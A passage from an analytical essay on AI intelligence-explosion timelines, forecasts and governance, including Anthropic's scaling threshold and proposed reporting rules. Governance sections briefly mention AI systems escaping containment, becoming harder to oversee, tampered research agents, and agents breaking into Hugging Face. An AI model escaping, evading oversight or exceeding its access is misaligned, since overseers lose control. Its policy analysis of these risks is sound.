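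Some apparent transfer may be the recovery of skills that earlier training had damaged. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that a model trained for too long to copy worked solutions loses some of its ability on unfamiliar tasks, and that reinforcement learning mostly restores what it lost. This can't explain the gains Huan and colleagues found, because their reinforcement learning started from the original model. But it could explain some of the gains in commercial models, which usually go through both kinds of training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills better than copying does, but adds little to them.

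The lack of automatic scoring may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another had open-ended conversations, and its replies were scored by a reward model that had learned from human judgements to predict which answers people prefer.

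| Test | Before training | After training on mathematics | After training on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 72% | 80% | 79% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 59% | 83% | 82% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4% | 30% | 61% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but mathematics training produced only about half the possible gain in conversation. Adding more checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many of these questions, across several subjects, also scored only 30% on open-ended requests.

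A reward model can replace an exact check. This finding is useful for automated research because developers could build such a model for any field in which people can recognize good work. But the model still needs a large set of human judgements, and it can only reward what people notice. A reader may prefer a legal argument that a court would reject. Yin and colleagues also used another language model to judge the open-ended answers, so the 61% measures that model's preferences.

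The experiment closest to real office work comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 long tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers, but not writing software. The model's success rate on new tasks of the same kind rose from 10% to 27.5%. It also improved on five outside benchmarks, by 2.8 to 9.6 percentage points. Two of these tested software engineering, and the model's score on the harder one rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

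The model's habits also changed. On the software tasks, it ran formal tests in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. Checking one's work is useful in nearly every profession, so habits like this might transfer much more widely than programming knowledge. But Mehta and colleagues did only one full training run, which mixed copying with reinforcement learning, and they don't claim statistical significance. A program could score every task, including the office work, so the experiment doesn't show whether good habits carry over to work that is hard to score.

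All of these models were far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may transfer skills better. The experiments also didn't test whether a better training method helps in every field. A company could test this by taking an algorithm that AI had developed on programming tasks and using it to train a model in law. If the algorithm cut the compute needed to a tenth in both fields, the gain would have transferred fully, even if training on programming didn't itself improve the model's legal skills.

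### Signs of each outcome

In the early months of an explosion, AI would improve dramatically at programming and mathematics whether or not the gains were going to spread. The differences would appear in other places:

| What to watch | If gains stay narrow | If gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that developers haven't worked on | Little change while programming scores soar | Scores rise within a model generation or two |
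| Expert help needed to teach AI a new field | As much as before | Less with each generation |
| Learning an unfamiliar task during use | Little improvement after many attempts | Clear improvement after a few |
| Automatic scores and the verdicts of experts | Scores rise faster than the verdicts | Both rise together |
| Science | Rapid progress in proofs and simulations only | Progress also in judging messy evidence and planning laboratory work |

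If Reed is right, AI would also improve faster at the jobs for which companies had used it longest and shared the results than at similar jobs without that history. If new training methods were responsible, AI would improve at both kinds of job together, including jobs it had never done commercially.

The need for expert help may be the easiest of these signs to measure. Suppose a company needs 10,000 hours of specialists' time to make a model as good as an ordinary tax adviser. It could later measure how many hours newer models need in professions of similar difficulty that it hadn't yet worked on, such as insurance assessment or town planning. Suppose algorithms had become a hundred times as efficient by then. If the requirement had fallen to 100 hours, AI could soon learn the remaining professions one after another. If it was still 9,000 hours, the explosion in AI research would be doing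 little to help AI learn those professions.

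## How much sooner would transformative change come?

Suppose that general AI is ten years away at today's pace of progress, and that AI takes over AI research after three years. Seven years' worth of progress then remain. If progress becomes five times as fast, that progress takes 1.4 years, and general AI arrives after 4.4 years instead of ten.

This assumes that faster research speeds up everything general AI still needs. But half of the remaining progress might depend on real-world data and experience from using AI, which would keep accumulating at the old pace. If that half can't begin until the research half is finished, the research takes 0.7 years and the rest takes 3.5, so general AI arrives after 7.2 years in total. Running the two halves at the same time would shorten that only to 6.5 years.

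### What moves the date

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the number of years until general AI.

| Assumption | All remaining progress speeds up | Half stays at the old pace, in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Progress becomes 2 times as fast, not 5 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Progress becomes 20 times as fast | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| AI takes over AI research after 1 year, not 3 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
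| AI takes over AI research after 5 years | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| General AI is 20 years away at today's pace, not 10 | 6.4 | 13.2 |

As long as research speeds up at least a few times over, the share of work that stays slow affects the estimated arrival date most. It also determines how much the other assumptions matter. If everything speeds up, assuming that general AI would take twenty years without the speed-up, rather than ten, delays its arrival by only two years. If half the work stays slow, the same change delays it by six years. In that case, infinitely fast research would save only 0.7 years compared with a fivefold speed-up.

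Nobody has measured this share. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a lack of data could hold back self-improving AI. If Reed's argument about skills that need practice is right, the share would be high for work such as management.

The example also keeps the pace constant for three years and then raises it suddenly. But AI is already helping, so "today's pace" has to include that help, or the calculation counts it twice.

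### How many years of progress fit into one

A fivefold speed-up is close to what some researchers expect. In a survey cited by Davidson and Houlden, five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be if a company could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5.

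Davidson and Houlden start their simulation with a workforce of this kind, which supplies 900 times as much research labour as before. They keep computing power fixed and let only software improve. For each run, they draw four numbers at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research labour (r), with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
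| Room left in software, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of research when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero when software can't improve any further. With the middle values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. Progress then slows, though it remains much faster than before AI took over.

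In 57% of the simulation runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. It made the same progress within four months in 41% and 12% of runs, respectively. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent rate, when better software and more computing power each contributed about half. Since only software improves in the simulation, it must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one, and twenty times as fast to produce ten.

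Those results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. In the range Davidson and Houlden use, there is a 60% chance that progress initially speeds up by a factor of at least 6, and a 17% chance that it does so by a factor of at least 20. These probabilities are almost the same as the results of the full simulation. Whether progress then accelerates or fades seems to matter much less over a single year, though it would matter more over several.

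Davidson and Houlden cautiously chose 8 as the middle value for the speed-up. Different methods gave 10, 15, 21 and 28, but less capable AI would probably have found many of the easy improvements before the full workforce arrived. The middle value for r is also a judgement. They start with the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, raise it to 4 and then lower it to 1.2, for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson. Any of these adjustments could be wrong by enough to move r across the threshold of 1.

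The model assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. With the ρ of −0.4 that Epoch AI used in its argument against a software explosion, research could never go more than about six times as fast. Software could then deliver at most three years of progress in one year, which rules out ten. The simulation also leaves out pauses for people to understand new systems or check that they are safe, which would slow progress. It leaves out new chips too, which would speed progress up and which companies would almost certainly keep buying.

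Davidson and Houlden don't have much confidence in the exact numbers, but they reach the same broad conclusion with two variants of the model, one that includes retraining and one in which full automation builds up gradually. In the original example, general AI would arrive after 5.3 years if AI made three years' worth of progress each year, and after 3.7 years if it made ten. But the simulation measures only how good AI is at AI research, so its results can be converted into arrival times for general AI this way only if the gains extend to AI's other abilities.

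### From better AI to a changed economy

General AI could exist for some time before it changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes an intelligence explosion leading to a technology explosion, in which AI speeds up science and engineering in general. An industrial explosion follows, in which AI and robots build more factories, power plants and robots.

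*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the technology explosion would probably fit a century of progress into a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, because ideas get harder to find, a century of progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that time, nearly doubling every year.

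AI could supply that growth. The computing power available to run AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability has been falling about tenfold, so the amount of AI labour has been growing about 25-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their conservative scenario that AI research effort grows only fivefold a year once it has caught up with human effort, which would still be ten-million-fold growth in a decade. They raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, and the growth in the conservative scenario is a thousand times that.

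This allowance assumes that more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, and often it can. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest extremely well. But more thinking can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for three years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow progress in other fields. Averaging may be a fair way to measure scientific progress, but it is a poor guide to when transformative change would come, because a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not transform the economy if medicine, energy and construction had hardly changed.

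Their decade also begins late, when AI can do almost all the thinking involved in research in every field, which they expect within two decades. A system that can only do AI research is far from that point. Specialized AI can transform single fields earlier, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but it doesn't give all of science a larger workforce.

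The industrial explosion needs robots as well. In today's economy, doubling the number of machines doesn't double output, because the number of workers stays about the same. If factories could also make robots that do the workers' jobs, output could grow much faster. 80,000 Hours cites an analysis by Epoch AI researchers in which general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year, which would double output about every two years and eight months. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that they could make at least 100 million human-sized robots instead. People would have to build the first of these robots, so an industrial explosion would start fairly gradually.

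Suppose that, at the pace before general AI, transformative change would take another 30 years of research and building after general AI arrives. If general AI makes all of that work ten times as fast, it takes three years. If only half the work speeds up, and the other half is construction, testing and licensing that can't go any faster and has to be done in sequence with the rest, it takes 16.5 years.

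| Order of events | Everything after general AI speeds up | Half stays at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion first, general AI after 4.4 years | 7.4 years | 20.9 years |
| General AI first, after 10 years | 13 years | 26.5 years |

An early explosion brings transformative change forward by 5.6 years in either column. The slow work delays it by 13.5 years in either row. If the slow work also delayed general AI to 7.2 years, an early explosion would bring transformative change forward by only 2.8 years.

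Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's sceptical essay on his blog, doubts for a similar reason that the dispute matters much in practice. He expects AI to look "godlike" by 2040 whether or not an intelligence explosion happens first.

### Revenue that pays for more computing power

Transformative change could also start before general AI and without a software explosion, if AI brings in enough money to pay for its own expansion. According to 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run might do work worth $20 or even $200 an hour. The owner can spend the profit on more chips to run more copies of the AI and train better models. Revenue at the leading companies had recently been multiplying by four to five each year, and their computing power by three to four.

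Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, and these improve AI further. The loop can work inside one company long before it affects the wider economy. In the simplest version of their condition, progress sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested a strength of about 0.4 for the software loop, so the economic loops would have to supply more than about 0.6.

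We don't know whether they do, because the calculation needs five more numbers and there is little evidence on four of them. Epoch AI's data give an estimate of the other, the effect of training compute on capabilities. Investors still provide most of the money that AI companies spend, so revenue is only a rough guide to what the companies can afford. The economic loops also take longer, because they involve raising money and building data centres. But they could shorten the slow half of the original example. If customers' growing use of AI made real-world data accumulate twice as fast, general AI would arrive after about 5.5 years instead of 7.2.

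GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI, estimates how much growth reinvestment might produce. It starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks, which is far short of general AI. 80,000 Hours reports that with the default settings, the economy doubles within five years and is 30 times as large after 15. People who expect this kind of slow take-off think the change would build up over five to 20 years, while those who expect a software explosion think the fastest phase of AI progress would take three to 12 months. Both groups expect the world to be transformed and disagree mainly about which feedback loop would cause it.

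### Construction, regulation and adoption

A sceptic can accept that AI research will speed up enormously and still expect the rest of the world to change slowly. Most businesses need many kinds of work that depend on one another, so a company with unlimited programmers still has to wait for permits, deliveries and customers. If AI became superb at programming and mathematics but not much else, its owners would run out of profitable uses for it. An extra chip would earn less than it cost, and the economic loop would stop. 80,000 Hours, which thinks explosive growth is plausible, concedes that something like this happens with most technologies, as when everybody has electric light and stops buying more of it.

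The best evidence for this view is a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. AI had improved dramatically over the period they were looking back on, so large gains in ability evidently don't produce large economic gains straight away.

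But the survey mostly covers years in which AI could only assist people. 80,000 Hours expects AI systems that can do a whole job to spread faster than earlier technologies, because they could fill existing positions without the company having to reorganize around them. Anthropic's sales also suggest faster change than the executives expect. Its annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came out. Four more years at that rate would make its revenue as large as the world economy, so growth has to slow soon unless AI transforms the economy first. The project's forecasters expect it to slow, and assume that the current rate has already fallen to between five- and sevenfold a year.

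Data centre construction depends on local politics as well as engineering. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also cite the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, which was much less hands-off than its earlier policy, as a reason to take political barriers more seriously. If progress still depends on more computing power, even small obstacles to selling AI would matter, because they would reduce the revenue that pays for new data centres.

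Doubts about the speed-up itself make the sceptics' case stronger. Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is far too weak to sustain itself, and Ord shows that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. In the original example, if AI research became only one and a half times as fast after three years, general AI would arrive after 7.7 years, even if all the remaining work sped up. If half of that work continued at the old pace, general AI would take 8.8 years, and most of the advantage of an early explosion would be gone.

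Delays from construction, regulation and adoption would mostly come between a software explosion inside an AI company and its effects on everybody else. The explosion itself needs neither customers nor permits for new factories.

### The latest forecasts

Forecasts for the automation of AI research cluster around 2028. In the April update, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project gave mid-2028 as his median date for an automated coder, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. His colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

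Forecasts for general AI are mostly later. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and on the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and people with a strong forecasting record about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

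| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that can build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
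| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The experts give such AI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so the chance they give for 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%.

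In a later update, AI Futures Project reports slightly earlier dates and a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup factor minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup factor of about 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the automated coder in the first half of 2028.

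The result depends less on today's speed-up than on how quickly the gain doubles. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation gives 33 months. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, it gives 13 months. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's estimate would move to early 2030.

Two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. But he guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, thought the combined model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

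OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a forecast, and 80,000 Hours considers it probably too optimistic. Clark works for a company that benefits if people expect rapid progress, though this doesn't make him wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, has found that its experts tend to underestimate AI progress, and it believes its median expert still does.

### Different events or real disagreement

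Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 arises because the forecasts are about different events. The two Metaculus dates are more than four years apart, although both are from the same month. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who work together and define an automated coder the same way, differ by only two years. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a particularly demanding definition, because AI falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date.

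The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. AI Futures Project estimates how soon each milestone would arrive if developers went as fast as technically possible. Metaculus asks when events will actually happen, so its forecasters have to allow for regulation, wars and deliberate pauses.

Definitions can't easily explain the whole gap, though. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 and make all progress five times as fast from then on. General AI would then arrive in 2050 only if it were still 110 years away in 2028 at the old pace. Hardly anyone who expects automated AI research that soon would think general AI was so far off. So a forecaster who predicts general AI in 2050 must expect AI research to be automated later, expect a smaller speedup, or think that much of the remaining work can't go faster.

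The last possibility could reconcile the dates. If half the progress after 2028 keeps its old pace, general AI could arrive by 2050 if it were only 37 years away at that pace in 2028. A person could then agree with Clark about AI research and with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts about general AI, without assuming anything very strange about either. The disagreement would be about how much of the work in medicine, law or management can be sped up by research inside an AI company.

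Even forecasters who expect automated coders soon are unsure how long it would then take to develop AI that equals top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Halstead estimated this time using simulations, capping it at two, five or ten years in some and setting no cap in others. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months.

80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which both milestones come later. AI progress gradually slows after 2028, as computing power becomes harder to expand. AI remains uneven and can't plan over long periods or keep learning, but it is useful enough to attract further investment. Sometime in the 2030s, researchers solve the remaining problems and the software loop starts. In this scenario, automating AI research and reaching general AI depend on the same missing abilities, so the two would come close together.

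### Dating the speed-up instead

Because of these differences, a date for general AI is a poor guide to when change speeds up. In the original example, AI research speeds up after three years, whether general AI arrives after 4.4 years or 7.2. Somebody who watched only for general AI would notice the speed-up between 1.4 and 4.2 years late. The date also doesn't show how sudden the change is. In the 4.4-year case, 70% of the progress towards general AI happens in the last third of that time.

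The economy could be transformed before or after general AI arrives. In the GATE model, growth takes off when AI can do a tenth of economically important tasks, long before it is general. But if building factories, running trials and getting permits take as long as they do now, general AI could arrive many years before most people's lives change much.

Forecasts of the pace of progress would be more useful. In a pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, METR asked experts and superforecasters in August 2025 how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR has since estimated that progress at one company is about twice as fast as it was. That makes the forecasts look low, but they were about a larger increase and a different measure of progress.

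## How should governments and developers plan when the order is uncertain?

Governments and developers should tie their plans to the automation of AI research, because waiting for general AI could mean starting years too late. In the earlier example, AI takes over AI research after three years, progress becomes five times as fast, and general AI arrives after 4.4 years. If a new law takes two years to prepare and pass, and work on it starts when general AI arrives, it takes effect after 6.4 years. In those two years, AI makes as much progress as it would have made in ten at the old pace. If work starts when AI takes over AI research, the law still comes about seven months after general AI. To have the law ready when the speed-up begins, lawmakers would have to start after one year. Forecasts for automated AI research cluster around 2028, so they would have to start in 2026.

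The public may not see much of what happens before then. Companies use their best systems internally first, as Anthropic did with its unreleased models. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that as generations arrive faster, there is less time to check a new model before it helps build the next one. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the research organization RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe the AI agents that do this research as already a security problem. The agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so anyone who tampered with an agent could also influence later models.

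If AI masters AI research before law or diplomacy, it may not give officials good advice on governing an intelligence explosion until after the important decisions have been made. AI may help sooner with safety research, because some of it consists of the same coding and experiments as other AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems beat human experts on one AI safety problem. But they consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and say that recent models have become harder to oversee.

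### The September 2026 recommendations

In their paper, Chan and 21 co-authors expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

They worry that threats could grow faster than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and distribute every dose of a vaccine. As people do less AI research, they could also lose the expertise to notice when it goes wrong. A state or company could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one, which might tempt rivals to act first.

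They put visibility first, and suggest that companies send governments and independent auditors standardized reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how the research budget is divided. The reports would also cover how a company decides to use a new system more widely among its own staff, how it oversees that system, and what has gone wrong. They could usefully include the time between model generations, which limits how fast the loop can run. Outside evaluators could test models before internal use, or auditors could work inside the company. The paper compares this with American regulation of nuclear power and banks.

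The next priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on safeguards, such as close monitoring of automated research. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how fast capabilities grow and having an option to shut down high-stakes experiments. Some work might have to be done on networks with no outside connection, so that a system could not escape or be leaked. Tax breaks, prizes and grants of computing power could direct more AI research towards safety or neglected diseases. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share incident reports, rehearse an explosion in war games, and develop ways to verify an agreement to slow down before one is needed.

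Finally, Chan and colleagues want society to prepare to adapt. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and a loss of control over AI, and learn to use AI safely in their own work. To protect checks on power, governments could require their own AI to follow the law, and could give citizens access to AI that can detect and document abuses. They also recommend funding medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks.

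A speed limit would be the hardest of these measures to define. If it applied to the public benchmark index, a company could comply while its unreleased systems improved much faster, so regulators would need the reports before they could enforce the limit.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

Preparing for everything at once would be wasteful, because later AI could do some of the work far better. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI soon transforms drug discovery, expanding the manual search today helps only until then. They would also mostly postpone preparing for nanotechnology and technology for altering human preferences, though they want a few people to develop expertise now.

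Their test is whether the problem, or the best opportunity to solve it, comes before AI that can help. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. Asking a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power wouldn't work, because the same group would control it.

Other opportunities close early even if the problem itself comes late:

- Early rules can last. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major agreement on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years.
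- Treaties take years to negotiate, and the leaders in office when an explosion starts may remain there until it is over.
- Some bargains work only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources after an explosion to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

Governments that prepare early can also get help from AI sooner. Officials who handle sensitive material often can't use the best public models, and changing procurement rules and training staff takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting that help even a few months sooner could matter.

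MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this test to help from aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything and does what they intend. If uneven AI drives an early explosion, fewer problems can safely be left for later. If AI can design better AI but can't yet give good advice on a treaty, negotiators have to do that work themselves while AI progress is accelerating. Sometimes countries can delay the problem itself. For example, they could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system until much better AI can advise on how to govern space.

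They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point for the start of an explosion, such as AI automating 50% of machine learning researchers' labour. AI would probably reach that share early, while research was at most about twice as fast, but the share can also rise if AI does extra work of little value. A trigger based on the pace of progress avoids this problem but might come too late.

### Anthropic's threshold

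*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the AI research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is the doubling of the pace of progress that METR tried to measure, which counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues. Neither requires general AI, so the threshold would work even if an intelligence explosion came first.

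Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If better algorithms and more training compute each provide half of the progress, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must triple for total progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for algorithms, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the necessary gain at four to nine times, and at perhaps ten once ideas have become harder to find. A threshold for overall progress may therefore be met only after AI has transformed each researcher's work.

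Anthropic's policy allows for this delay by counting expected as well as observed doublings. On 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements lag, and Anthropic admits that in the past it has recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the company hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

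Stronger protection is needed once the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. A related goal was to automate the search for ways round its safeguards, and to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed in October, ahead of schedule. But the policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Zinner quotes the company as saying that it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

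On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay, which he might extend in January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to the latest model's public release, with limits on employees' use of the model. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because delaying training or internal use slows the company's internal research loop, while delaying a release leaves it intact.

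Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. If a generation takes three months, the wait would make each one about 15% longer. If generations took two weeks, it would double their length, so a fixed delay slows development proportionally more as generations get shorter.

### What companies have to report

No law in force by December 2026 gave governments all the information that Chan and colleagues want them to have. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and argue that existing mandatory reporting frameworks either cover the use of AI in a company's own research inadequately or don't specify which indicators to report. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

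Much of what the public knows about Anthropic therefore comes from voluntary disclosure, such as METR's redacted assessment. CyberScoop reports that the company has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. A developer that wasn't selling shares would not have had to file a prospectus.

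New American laws are possible but face a presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. He thinks bipartisan measures might win enough votes, including protection against the theft of models and perhaps mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and "kill switches".

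### Plans for three outcomes

Sarma and colleagues look for policies that work well whichever way AI develops. The main possibilities here are an early intelligence explosion that soon produces general AI, an early one that stays narrow, and no explosion at all.

An intelligence explosion that spreads to other fields leaves the least time to adapt, since general AI might follow within months. If it stays narrow, society has longer, but the danger in some fields could still be severe. AI could become superhuman at hacking, which relies on programming, while still giving poor advice to people responding to attacks. Without an explosion, general AI might arrive slowly or much later, but the problems of 2026, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, would remain.

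| Measure | Early explosion that spreads | Early explosion that stays narrow | No explosion | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports on AI research | Show when the speed-up starts | Show that other abilities lag | Show that restrictions can be lighter | Worth taking in all three |
| Securing models and monitoring research agents | Makes theft and sabotage harder | Guards systems that may be superb hackers | Guards against present threats | Worth taking in all three |
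| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Reveal a loss of control early | Reveal dangerous skills early | Reveal ordinary failures | Worth taking in all three |
| Emergency plans and AI tools for officials | Needed within months | Needed mainly for cyberattacks | Useful in other crises | Worth taking in all three |
| Developing ways to verify and enforce a pause | Essential | Useful for the most dangerous systems | Perhaps never used | Worth taking in all three, with checks against abuse |
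| A speed limit at twice the old pace | Buys time | Delays advances in mathematics and science | Never takes effect | Costly if the explosion would have been harmless |
| Isolated networks for all AI research | Contain escapes | Contain escapes | Slow down ordinary work | Costly if the forecast is wrong |
| A long pause now | Buys time to prepare | Buys time, but delays useful tools | Delays benefits for much less gain | Costly if the forecast is wrong |

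The measures worth taking in all three cases mostly provide information or make it possible to act later. They have drawbacks, since reports take staff time and could leak. But even if a government took them and no intelligence explosion came, the models would be better protected and the government would know more about the companies building them.

If no explosion comes, a speed limit would do less harm than a pause, because nobody would reach it. If METR is right, though, Anthropic is already moving at close to twice its old pace. Amodei has suggested two other approaches: limiting the computing power available for AI research, or blocking the training and use of new models until their developers have matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making AI safer.

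A software explosion could also keep accelerating under a fixed limit on computing power unless regulators kept lowering the limit. Requiring safeguards avoids this problem and doesn't depend on predicting the order of events. If a model is easy to make safe, the requirement causes only a short delay. But somebody has to decide which safeguards are good enough, and Amodei suggests giving a federal centre the legal power to judge when a pause is warranted.

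### Objections to acting early

Early restrictions could delay medical cures and other benefits, and people who might have lived would die. The harm depends on whether an explosion happens. In the original example, a one-year pause when AI takes over AI research moves general AI from 4.4 years to 5.4, still much sooner than the ten years it would take without the speed-up. A speed limit of twice the old pace moves it to 6.5 years. If the speed-up was never going to happen, a one-year pause moves general AI from ten years to 11. This is a good reason to wait for signs of acceleration before imposing a long pause, provided that somebody is tracking them.

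The models behind the warnings are also weak. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They take the return to research from estimates for three areas of AI. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, where progress would fade. They also assume that doubling researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast (λ is 1.4), although extra researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.6 and the return stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years.

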